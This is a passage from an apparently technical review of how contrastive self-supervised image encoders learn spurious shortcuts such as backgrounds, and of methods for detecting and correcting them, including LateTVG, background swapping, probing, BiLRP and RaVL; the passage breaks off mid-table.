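Cropping can teach the encoder to associate an object with its surroundings. If one crop of a photograph shows a duck and another shows only the lake, the loss pulls their representations together. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, describe the same problem in indoor scenes, where one crop might show a chair and another a table. They argue that cropping works so well on ImageNet because most of its photographs have a single object near the centre, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing.

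To test this, they trained MoCo-v2 on 118,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects, and separately on 118,000 single objects cut out of those scenes. They also trained it on a tenth of ImageNet, which has about as many images. The table shows mean average precision, a measure of classification quality, on another dataset, Pascal.

| Pretraining images | Full Pascal photographs | Single objects cut from Pascal |
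|---|---:|---:|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut from COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

Training on whole scenes gave the best results on whole photographs and the worst on isolated objects. The encoder may have learned to use backgrounds and neighbouring objects, which help on full photographs but are mostly missing from images of isolated objects. The results could also reflect the match between training and test images. To check this, Purushwalkam and Gupta used full photographs that contained either a table or a chair but not both. The encoder trained on isolated objects still scored slightly higher, at 74.9 against 73.6, but this gap is too small to decide between the two explanations.

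A standard test on full photographs would have favoured the encoder that relied more on context. Purushwalkam and Gupta therefore warn against using such photographs to judge how well an encoder recognises objects.

They also tried taking views from video, a more natural source. Objects in a video turn, move and pass behind other things, so two frames can show changes that no crop would produce. Using pairs of whole frames raised the score on isolated objects from 70.9 to 72.2. Tracking the same region from frame to frame and adding those regions as pairs raised it to 75.9, so most of the gain came from keeping the pair on one object.

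### The augmentation graph

All these results depend on which features the two views of an image tend to share. HaoChen and colleagues' augmentation graph, which underlies their spectral contrastive loss, makes it possible to calculate the consequences. Its nodes are views, and the edge between views x and x′ is weighted by the probability that a randomly chosen image produces that pair. Crops of two very similar lakes may be connected, but a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog almost never are. The graph covers all images that might occur, since a graph of the training images alone would have hardly any edges between different photographs.

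Let A be the matrix of these weights, and let Ā be the same matrix after dividing each entry by the square root of the product of its two views' total weights. For the spectral contrastive loss, HaoChen and colleagues show that

loss = ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² + constant

where each row of F is the representation of one view, rescaled according to how common that view is. An encoder with k outputs does best by using the k eigenvectors of Ā with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values across views, such as +1 for every view with water and −1 for every view with land. A large eigenvalue means that the two views of an image usually have similar values.

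HaoChen and colleagues use this to prove that a linear probe will do well if few lines join different classes, the graph has a limited number of well-connected clusters, and the encoder has more than twice as many outputs as the graph has clusters. The guarantee weakens when many lines join different classes, which may happen when the classes share a background.

Suppose that images fall equally often into the four Waterbirds groups. Given one view of an image, the other view of the same image

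- belongs to the same group with probability 0.60;
- has the same background but looks like the other class with probability 0.25;
- has the same class but a different background with probability 0.10;
- differs in both with probability 0.05.

These numbers are invented, but the order is plausible. A crop can easily cut off a duck's bill and feet, while it seldom makes a lake look like a forest. In matrix form:

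| | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbird, water | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Waterbird, land | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Landbird, water | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Landbird, land | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Because the groups are equally large, this matrix is also Ā at the level of groups. It has four eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the probability that the two views agree on the corresponding pattern minus the probability that they disagree.

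| Pattern | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---:|
| Constant | 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Background | 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Class | 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Whether bird and background match | 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.05 | 0.30 |

Recording a pattern lowers the loss by the square of its eigenvalue. An encoder with two outputs uses one for the constant, leaving one for another pattern. Recording the background lowers the loss by 0.49 and recording the class lowers it by only 0.16, so the encoder keeps the background and drops the class.

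In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, the augmentations left every feature intact, so the features gave the same loss and the size of the weights determined which one the encoder learned. Here, encoding the background gives a lower loss than encoding the bird type. All four groups are equally large, so bird type and background are uncorrelated, and the problem would remain even in a perfectly balanced dataset.

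An encoder with three outputs keeps both features but gives the background a larger scale (±√0.70 ≈ ±0.84) than the class (±√0.40 ≈ ±0.63). Suppose the labelled images show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A classifier that separates them by the widest possible margin weights each feature by its scale. It gives a waterbird on land a score of 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 and so labels it a landbird. If the labelled images include all four groups, the class feature alone separates the birds correctly.

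### Do real augmentations preserve the background better?

Hamidieh and colleagues also find that the encoder can favor the background over the class when the groups are equally large, but their derivation is hard to follow because it swaps two symbols. The text defines α as the link between groups that share the spurious feature and β as the link between groups that share the class, but the formula reverses them. As printed, the result gives the spurious feature the smaller margin, although their conclusion requires the larger one, as in the calculation above.

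They also measured how often augmentations make groups hard to tell apart. For each pair of groups, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP representations to distinguish the two, then tested it on heavily augmented images. A high error means that augmented images from one group are often mistaken for images from the other. The table shows the average error in per cent.

| Dataset | Groups that share the spurious feature | Groups that share the class | Groups that share neither |
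|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

On all four datasets, augmented images were easier to confuse with the other class than with the other value of the spurious feature, which supports the assumption behind the four-group example. However, classification errors are only a rough measure of the graph's weights, because a classifier could make more errors on birds than on backgrounds even without augmentation. The augmentations also differed slightly from those used in pretraining, which included blur but not random colour changes.

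### Resampling during pretraining

A common remedy in supervised learning is to show the network rare groups more often. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this during pretraining with SimSiam, using the true group labels. They matched the group proportions to those of the validation data (balancing), discarded images from large groups until all groups were the same size (downsampling), or repeated images from small groups (upsampling). Each time, they then trained the linear classifier on labelled data without the spurious correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

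| Dataset | Original | Balancing | Downsampling | Upsampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 24.1 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 |

Resampling helped a little on CelebA and MetaShift but did serious harm on Spurious CIFAR-10. The graph shows why resampling might fail to help, since the augmentations can still favour the background when the groups are equal, but it doesn't account for the harm. That may come from the encoder seeing less variety, because downsampling discards images and upsampling repeats a few of them many times. Average accuracy on Spurious CIFAR-10 also fell, from 75.0% to 53.1% and 57.4%, which suggests that the representations got worse in general.

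We can learn very little from the Waterbirds row. Average accuracy with the original training set was 50.7% on a two-class task, so the encoder had learned almost nothing useful about the birds for resampling to improve.

### LateTVG: making a view by pruning the encoder

It is hard to design an image augmentation that changes the spurious feature when nobody knows what that feature is. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore change the encoder instead of the image. Their method, LateTVG (late-layer transformation-based view generation), works as follows:

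1. Make two views of an image with the usual augmentations.
2. Pass the first view through the encoder.
3. Pass the second through a copy of the encoder in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero.
4. Train the encoder to make the two outputs similar, and from time to time choose again which weights to remove.

The developer discards the pruned copy after training. The idea is that both core and spurious features are mainly in the late layers, and that pruning tends to damage what a network has learned about rare examples. The outputs of the pruned and unpruned networks then differ most for those examples, so training emphasises them more. Liao and colleagues analysed a remedy that relies on a similar effect, in which the neurons with the smallest weights are switched off.

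The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The third column averages the five best pruning settings.

| Dataset | SimSiam | With LateTVG, best setting | With LateTVG, five best settings | SimCLR | With LateTVG, best setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 45.5 | 59.3 |
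| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

The jump in worst-group accuracy on MetaShift, from 42.3% to 79.6%, is the most striking result and the least reliable. Hamidieh and colleagues give an average accuracy of 70.1% for the same method and dataset, but a model's average cannot be lower than its accuracy on its worst group. Either the two figures come from different models or one of them is wrong. The same problem affects coloured MNIST (80.6% average, 83.1% worst group) and Waterbirds (54.8% average, 56.3% worst group). The average over the five best settings is probably a better guide, and it still shows a gain of 18 points on MetaShift but a loss on coloured MNIST.

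Training with LateTVG doesn't require group labels, but selecting the settings with the best worst-group accuracy does. A developer without such labels could not be sure of finding those settings.

Some evidence suggests that the method works as intended. On Waterbirds, the error in telling apart the representations of groups with the same class but different backgrounds rose from 9.4% to 13.5%. The error for groups with the same background but different classes hardly changed (44.9% to 44.6%), so the encoder became less sensitive to the background without becoming noticeably better at distinguishing the birds.

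Another test used ImageNet categories that networks often recognise from context. Hamidieh and colleagues covered each object with pieces of its surroundings, so that the category could be identified only from context. With light pruning, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 52.1% on these images, but only from 79.5% to 78.0% on the originals. With the heaviest pruning, both fell by more than ten points, which looks more like general damage than weaker reliance on context.

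The baselines are also weak because all these encoders started from random weights and were trained only on small datasets. Pretraining on more varied data made a much larger difference than LateTVG did. A SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 79.3% on the worst Waterbirds group without LateTVG.

### The network matters too

Saunshi and colleagues object that theories like the augmentation graph leave out the network. The graph can explain why an encoder groups ducks together only if views of different ducks overlap, directly or through a chain of similar views. If no two images produce the same view, the graph splits into one cluster per image. An encoder could then swap the representations of ducks and gulls at random without raising the loss, and a linear probe would distinguish them little better than chance.

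Researchers tested whether real augmentations overlap by training a network to recognise which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same class a view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views. The augmentation graph, which links images that share views, is therefore nearly disconnected for CIFAR-10, yet contrastive learning works well there.

The encoder's architecture also affects what it ignores. Saunshi and colleagues added to each image a few random-looking pixels that identified it, and kept them in every view. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a much lower loss than a ResNet, but a linear probe on their representations had close to chance accuracy. The ResNet ignored the pixels and classified the objects about as well as it did without them. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations and no added pixels, the three architectures behaved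 alike. The differences grew when Saunshi and colleagues removed cropping and flipping, so architecture seems to matter most when the augmentations are weak.

The same happened with text. On a set of news articles, a simple model that uses only which words occur reached about 90% accuracy under four augmentations, while a transformer did poorly under some of them.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues found that when positive pairs keep some factors fixed, no amount of data lets the loss recover the underlying structure unless the network's design rules out distorted solutions.

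Despite the objection, the four-group calculation still holds in a narrower form. For linear encoders with a fixed set of features, Saunshi and colleagues prove a guarantee involving eigenvalues that depend on both the features and the augmentations. If the only features available are bird type, background and whether the two match, the calculation again gives 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30. It therefore describes an encoder that can recognise these features but not individual photographs, whereas a more flexible encoder can lower its loss in other ways.

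### Can augmentations that destroy the label help?

The principle of good views holds that an augmentation should never remove what the task needs. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Feature Dropout* for encoders that serve several tasks. They point out that common augmentations already break the rule. For example, greyscale conversion removes colour, which helps to identify birds. A developer who wanted the encoder to ignore colour could just convert every image to greyscale.

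In their view, augmentations mainly keep the encoder from relying on a single easy feature. They tested this with a viewmaker network, which learns small image changes that raise the encoder's loss. It resembles the lens of Minderer and colleagues, but its changes are random, so a feature it obscures in one view may survive in another. On photographs overlaid with digits, it sometimes added pixels that made the digit unreadable. The table gives linear-probe accuracy, in per cent, for the viewmaker and the standard SimCLR augmentations.

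| Overlay on CIFAR-10 photographs | Photograph: standard | Photograph: viewmaker | Overlay: standard | Overlay: viewmaker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.2 | 84.5 | – | – |
| Shape | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digit | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| Letter | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

Obscuring an overlaid digit improved recognition of both the photograph and the digit itself, but obscuring overlaid letters slightly worsened recognition of the photograph. The improvement was larger for recordings of spoken digits over background noise, where the viewmaker reached 60.8% accuracy on the digit and 97.0% on the type of noise, compared with 53.6% and 43.3% for the better of two standard sets of augmentations.

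Tamkin and colleagues also prove that if a linear encoder has partly learned one feature, adding noise to that feature in one of the views makes the next training step improve the other features more. The proof assumes that the encoder's weights are small and that it has not already learned the other features well. Their simulations suggest that the added noise speeds up the learning of weak features over a whole training run and does little harm to the learning of the dominant feature.

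These findings are more consistent with the principle of good views than they may seem, because Tian and colleagues assume a single known task, for which losing the digit either does no harm or makes the task impossible. An encoder meant for several tasks needs the digit to survive augmentation often enough that it learns the digit, but not so often that it ignores everything else. However, the overlays were uncorrelated with the objects in the photographs, so the experiments do not show how well the approach works when the two are correlated.

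### Swapping backgrounds

A developer who knows that the background is the problem can change the background directly. In the four-group example, suppose the augmentation has probability q of replacing each view's background with a random one. The two views' backgrounds stay linked only if neither is replaced, so the background's eigenvalue falls to 0.70(1 − q)², while the class's eigenvalue stays at 0.40. The two eigenvalues are equal when q is about 0.24. Above that, an encoder with room for only one of the two features keeps the class. With a moderate q, an encoder with three outputs can still record both.

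*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) tested background augmentations with MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, which matches views through cluster assignments. It reports substantial improvements on various tasks and better robustness to several changes in the test images, including changed backgrounds. The masks that separate objects from backgrounds came from a method that needs no labels.

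Where such masks are unreliable, a small amount of manual labeling may be enough. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) marked the bird on a coarse grid in 287 Waterbirds images and trained a network to find it in the rest. Their method, AutoBackSwap, then cuts out each bird, fills the hole with a generated background, and pastes the bird onto the background of another image.

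For supervised classifiers trained without conflicting examples, worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% with AutoBackSwap. The next-best method reached 79.1%, even though it used exact outlines of the birds in every training image. Heavy general-purpose augmentation, which blended images together and changed their colours, lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%. Stronger augmentation therefore does not solve the problem if it leaves the spurious feature easier to recognise than the bird.

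Roder and Schweighofer did not test the method in contrastive pretraining, but two further results suggest that it could be adapted. Choosing each background at random, without class labels, still gave 91.7% accuracy. Filling the hole with the image's average colour instead of a generated realistic background lowered accuracy by only about two points. However, accuracy fell sharply when the grid labels covered too little of the bird, presumably because parts of it stayed in the background.

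All these methods assume that the developer already knows which feature is spurious and can separate it from the rest of the image. The developer can cut a bird out from the lake behind it, but no similar cut would remove gender from the CelebA portraits and leave the hair.

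## How to find out whether an encoder uses a shortcut

For any spurious feature, such as the background behind a bird, there are three possibilities:

- The feature is missing if no classifier can recover it from the representation.
- It is encoded if some classifier can recover it.
- It is relied on if changing it changes the result that matters, such as the similarity of two images or a classifier's prediction.

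An encoder must encode a feature to rely on it, but an encoded feature may have almost no effect on the results.

Suppose two encoders each represent a photograph with two numbers, one for the bird (positive for waterbirds, negative for landbirds) and one for the background (positive for water, negative for land). In the first encoder, the bird number is ±1 and the background number is ±0.1. In the second, the bird number is ±0.1 and the background number is ±1. The table gives the cosine similarity between a photograph of a duck on a lake and two other photographs.

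| Encoder | Duck in a field | Sparrow by a lake |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large bird number | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Large background number | −0.98 | 0.98 |

A linear probe can identify the background perfectly from either encoder's output, because the sign of one number is enough. But an image search for the duck on the lake would return the duck in the field with one encoder and the sparrow with the other. We therefore can't tell from the probe's score whether the background determines the search results.

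Reliance on a shortcut also depends on how people use the encoder. A classifier trained on the representation could ignore the background number even when it is large, but a similarity search uses the representation as it is.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the same gap in research on language models. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe can find a property that the model does not use. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) shows that the distinction also matters for planted shortcuts, with an encoder that still recorded the shapes of clothes when each image also carried an easy colour cue.

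### Accuracy by group

Comparing accuracy between groups, as in the Waterbirds example, needs group labels and tests the encoder and the classifier together.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier used representations from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. All the positive scans came from a collection on GitHub, while the negative scans came from both that collection and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

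The classifier got every NIH scan right but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative GitHub scans in the test set (40%). Its accuracy averaged over the two classes was still 88.6%. With so few negative GitHub scans, the true false-alarm rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

A gap between groups can have causes other than a shortcut. The GitHub scans were more varied than the NIH ones, so they may have been harder to classify. The encoder may also have recorded the signs of disease well enough, but the classifier may have used them poorly.

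Developers who lack group labels can sometimes infer them. In *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, an expert picks a few examples for each value of the spurious feature. The method averages the representations of each value's examples and uses these averages to label the remaining images. This saves a lot of work, but the labels will be poor if the encoder barely records the feature.

### Probes and erasure

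A probe for a suspected feature needs labels for that feature but not for the later task. The feature should be uncorrelated with the task label in the images used for the probe. If bird type and background match in 95% of the images, a background probe would score 95% even on an encoder that records only the bird. If all four combinations of bird type and background were equally common, the same probe would score 50%.

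A low probe score is only weak evidence that a feature is missing, since a different probe might recover it. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small encoders on simulated images with three known factors. The training method, LeJEPA, matches two views without negatives. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the factors abruptly became harder to recover partway through training. More flexible probes showed the same drop, but Kakati does not conclude that the information was gone.

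The training loss did not reveal this decline, because it kept falling. Eight of eleven label-free quality measures, including effective rank, were better for the runs that declined than for those that did not. Even the best automatic alarm, chosen with hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines in time. This experiment does not show whether contrastive encoders decline in the same way, because SimCLR failed to learn anything from these images.

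To test for reliance, one can erase the feature from the representation and see whether the results change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models. If h is a representation and w is the direction a linear probe uses, scaled to length 1, the erased version is

h − (wᵀh)w

In practice, researchers repeat this with new probes, because a second probe can often find what the first one missed. In the two-encoder example, erasing the background raises the similarity between the two ducks to 1 for both encoders. Before the erasure, the similarity was already 0.98 for the encoder with the large bird number, but −0.98 for the other.

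*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that the test assumes the erasure procedure is precise enough to remove the target property. If bird and background are strongly correlated in the probe's training data, the probe's direction may contain some of both, and erasing it would damage the information about the bird. Accuracy would then fall even if the classifier had never used the background.

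Erasure can also remove too little. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied it to language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing the label the models had to predict left their accuracy mostly unchanged, probably because the representations held the same information in several places. So unchanged accuracy does not show that the erased feature was irrelevant.

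### Paired images

Changing the image avoids having to find the right direction in the representation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts a similar test of the horse Clever Hans, who could no longer answer when investigators hid the questioner's face.

To test an encoder, one could take a photograph of a duck on a lake, replace the lake with a field, and measure the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the altered photograph. A similarity of 0.7 means little by itself, but one can compare it with the similarity after replacing the duck with a sparrow and keeping the lake. If that is 0.9, the encoder responds more strongly to the background than to the bird.

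Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a "spurious score" for classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the spurious signal to images that lack it and that the model does not assign to the associated class. The score is the share of these images that the model then assigns to that class. They count a model as relying on the signal if its score is above 0.85, and as free of such reliance if its scores for all the signals and classes are below 0.1.

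Paired images give the clearest evidence that an encoder relies on a feature, but only if someone thought to change that feature. The edit can also change other things, for example by leaving a visible outline around the duck. Pasting the duck onto a second lake is a useful control because it leaves the same outline without changing the type of background. Like background swapping, the test is hard to apply to a feature such as gender.

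### Explaining a similarity score

All the tests so far require someone to name a possible shortcut first. Attribution methods can suggest one by estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Most were designed to explain one prediction from one input, but a contrastive encoder compares two inputs. A logo in one image can raise the similarity score only if something in the other image matches it, so the method has to attribute the score to pairs of parts.

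Kauffmann and colleagues use a method called BiLRP to attribute the similarity of two images to their pixels. The similarity is the sum, over all the encoder's outputs, of the output for one image times the output for the other. BiLRP first traces each output back through the network, layer by layer, to divide it among the pixels. It then multiplies the shares for one image by the shares for the other.

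Suppose one output is 0.8 for the first image, with 0.6 due to a logo and 0.2 due to a truck. For the second image it is 0.5, with 0.4 due to a logo and 0.1 due to a truck. This output adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to the similarity, which BiLRP splits as follows:

| | Logo in image 2 | Truck in image 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logo in image 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Truck in image 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The two logos account for 60% of this output's contribution and the two trucks for only 5%. Adding up the tables for all outputs gives the full explanation.

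Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive a related method that also works between an image a and a caption b. It compares them with an uninformative image r (all black) and an uninformative text t (only padding). The contribution of image feature i together with text feature j is

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ · (Σₖ Jₖᵢ Kₖⱼ) · (b − t)ⱼ

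Here Jₖᵢ is the average sensitivity of the image encoder's k-th output to feature i along the straight line from r to a, and Kₖⱼ is the same for the text encoder. Apart from numerical error, the contributions add up exactly to

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, t) + f(r, t)

where f is the similarity. This is close to f(a, b) itself if the black image and the empty text have almost no similarity to anything. Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models match parts of captions to the right regions of images, though much better for some kinds of object than for others. Among the typical errors were cases where an object's usual context misled the model.

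### Text, faces and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in four pretrained encoders: PubMedCLIP, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, reports that it later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The figures given here for this work are from the preprint.

In PubMedCLIP, the similarity between X-rays of COVID-19 patients came largely from text-like markings on the scans. These markings may explain the false alarms on the GitHub scans. BiLRP revealed their influence without using any information about where the scans came from.

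The other three encoders were tested on ImageNet photographs of eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photographs, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. In the fish photographs, all three responded mainly to the people, and CLIP especially to their faces.

Kauffmann and colleagues then checked whether these findings predicted errors. They trained linear classifiers on the encoders and tested them on truck images that all had the logo added and on fish photographs that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

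| Encoder | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo added | Fish: original | Fish: only with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck results are convincing because the same photographs were tested with and without the logo, and only the encoder that BiLRP had linked to logos lost much accuracy. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original photographs stayed about the same, at 85.2%.

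The fish results are harder to interpret because the two columns use different sets of photographs. Even the supervised network lost two points, so part of the drop may be due to harder images. CLIP lost only 0.7 points more than the supervised network, compared with 5.5 more for Barlow Twins.

Linear classifiers identified the right kind of fish in at least three quarters of the photographs with people, where guessing would give about 6%. So the encoders must encode a good deal about the fish, unless the classifiers relied mostly on the surroundings. Kauffmann and colleagues write that the encoders suppress fish features, but it seems more likely that these features are encoded and contribute little to the similarity score.

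The differences between encoders have been traced mainly to their training methods. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops of it, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match two views using the person alone. Text and faces help CLIP match images to captions.

### Can people find an unknown shortcut from explanations?

The logo was easy to spot because it was visible and confined to one corner. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained supervised classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. They tried three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for concepts chosen by a person, and lists of influential training images.

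When the experimenters knew what the planted signal was, the pixel maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes, but worked less well for the blur. When they inspected only images without the signal, none of the methods reliably distinguished models that relied on it from models that did not. The pixel maps also produced false positives, marking the planted signal as important for models that did not use it.

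In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people who had not been told about the signal. Among those who had been told, only concept scores showed evidence of helping, and only when the signal was visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods on the same problem and reaches more favorable conclusions about some of them. Neither study covers attribution for similarity scores. Still, the results of Adebayo and colleagues are a good reason to treat the features highlighted in a BiLRP map as possible shortcuts and to check each one with altered images, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the logo.

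### RaVL: clustering image regions

Inspecting pairs of images one at a time is slow, and a person may notice only what they expect. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for shortcuts in image–text encoders fine-tuned on a specialised dataset. It needs images with class labels but no labels for spurious features. It first cuts each image into regions, computes a representation for each region, and clusters similar regions. Ideally, each cluster then contains one kind of feature, for example flowers or butterfly wings.

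Suppose a fine-tuned encoder classifies butterflies and beetles with these results:

| Class | Images with flowers | Accuracy | Images without flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Butterfly | 60 | 90% | 40 | 50% |
| Beetle | 20 | 30% | 80 | 80% |

RaVL calculates two numbers for the flower cluster:

1. The influence score asks whether flowers cause the mistakes or just appear in the same images. The encoder misclassifies 14 beetles with flowers. If the region that best matches the wrong answer is a flower in 11 of them, the score is 11/14 ≈ 0.79. RaVL takes the highest score over the classes and discards clusters below 0.25.
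2. The performance gap measures how much accuracy depends on flowers. For each class, RaVL takes the difference in accuracy and multiplies it by twice the share of images in the smaller column, so that a handful of images can't dominate. This gives 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 for butterflies and 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 for beetles, or 0.52 in total.

It then ranks the remaining clusters by their performance gap.

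Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 fine-tuned models that had each learned a planted correlation. On average, 62% of the ten regions RaVL ranked highest contained the planted feature, compared with 21% for a random ranking and no more than 20% for earlier methods. The figure was 91% in the 168 cases with the strongest effects, but 46% across 171 cases that used one CLIP model on ordinary photographs. The tests also gave RaVL the exact outlines of the regions, which a developer would not usually have.

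Varma and colleagues then applied the method to 12 publicly available models without planted correlations. One CLIP model was 48 points more accurate at recognising fast-food restaurants when the picture contained a shop sign. PubMedCLIP was 15 points more accurate at recognising an enlarged heart when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. Some gap will arise by chance, and a sign is a reasonable clue to what a restaurant sells. Varma and colleagues are therefore too generous in taking a performance gap above zero as evidence of a spurious correlation in all 12 models, although the clips are a much clearer case than the sign.

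RaVL can also use the top-ranked cluster to repair the encoder. It finds matching regions in the fine-tuning images and extracts likely class names from the captions. Further fine-tuning then pulls the other regions towards the right class name and pushes the suspect regions away from it. In the 106 cases where discovery had worked best, worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.7% for simply showing the encoder rare cases more often.

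The method will probably miss features that do not occupy a distinct region of the image, such as blur or a colour cast. It also needs test images that break the correlation, because there is nothing to compare if every butterfly is on a flower.

### How well do these methods work when data are scarce?

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested one method for finding shortcuts and five for correcting them under difficult conditions. Every model was a small supervised network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, rather than a contrastive encoder, so the study is mainly useful here for showing how the tests can fail.

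Most of its datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with only ten in each minority group, two of them for validation. A model that is right half the time on such a group has a one-in-four chance of classifying both validation images correctly, so a developer who tries twenty settings should expect about five perfect scores by luck. Average accuracy sometimes did not reveal the problem. On one set of tissue images, where the colour cast was correlated with the diagnosis, a model reached 99% on the validation images but only 9.2% on the worst group in the test set.

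The discovery method, SpRAy, maps the important pixels in each image and clusters the maps. Each cluster should correspond to one way of reaching a decision, and a person then judges which clusters reflect a shortcut. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. When the feature was the opacity of a watermark on portraits, only 20% of the images that SpRAy put in one minority group belonged there.

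For blond hair and gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups and often sorted the portraits by background colour instead. Background colour may have been a real shortcut that nobody had planted, but the researchers had no labels to check this. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the answer could have done so.

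The most consistent repair, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, doesn't need group labels because it generates its own paired images. An image generator changes each picture just enough to flip the classifier's answer, and a teacher decides whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if the generator flips the answer to "smiling" only by making a watermark bolder, the person is still not smiling, so the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

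This method had the highest average accuracy over the groups in six of nine tests. On the watermarked portraits where both classes had a minority group, it raised that average from 51.3% to 79.6%. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert, so the method still depends on someone who can tell the core feature from the spurious one. It brought no improvement on one version of the tissue images, and the researchers could not work out why because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated pictures showed cancer.

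## Missing or outweighed: the classifier on top, and the comparison with supervised learning

When a classifier gets most images of waterbirds on land wrong, either the encoder has discarded information about the bird or the classifier gives that information too little weight. To find out which, a developer can freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on images in which the background does not predict the label.

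### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with supervised networks. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on the original data, including the spurious correlation.
2. Discard the final linear layer and freeze the rest, which now serves as an encoder.
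3. Train a new linear layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group.

They compared it with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group. Two of the benchmarks contain text. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

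| Benchmark | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
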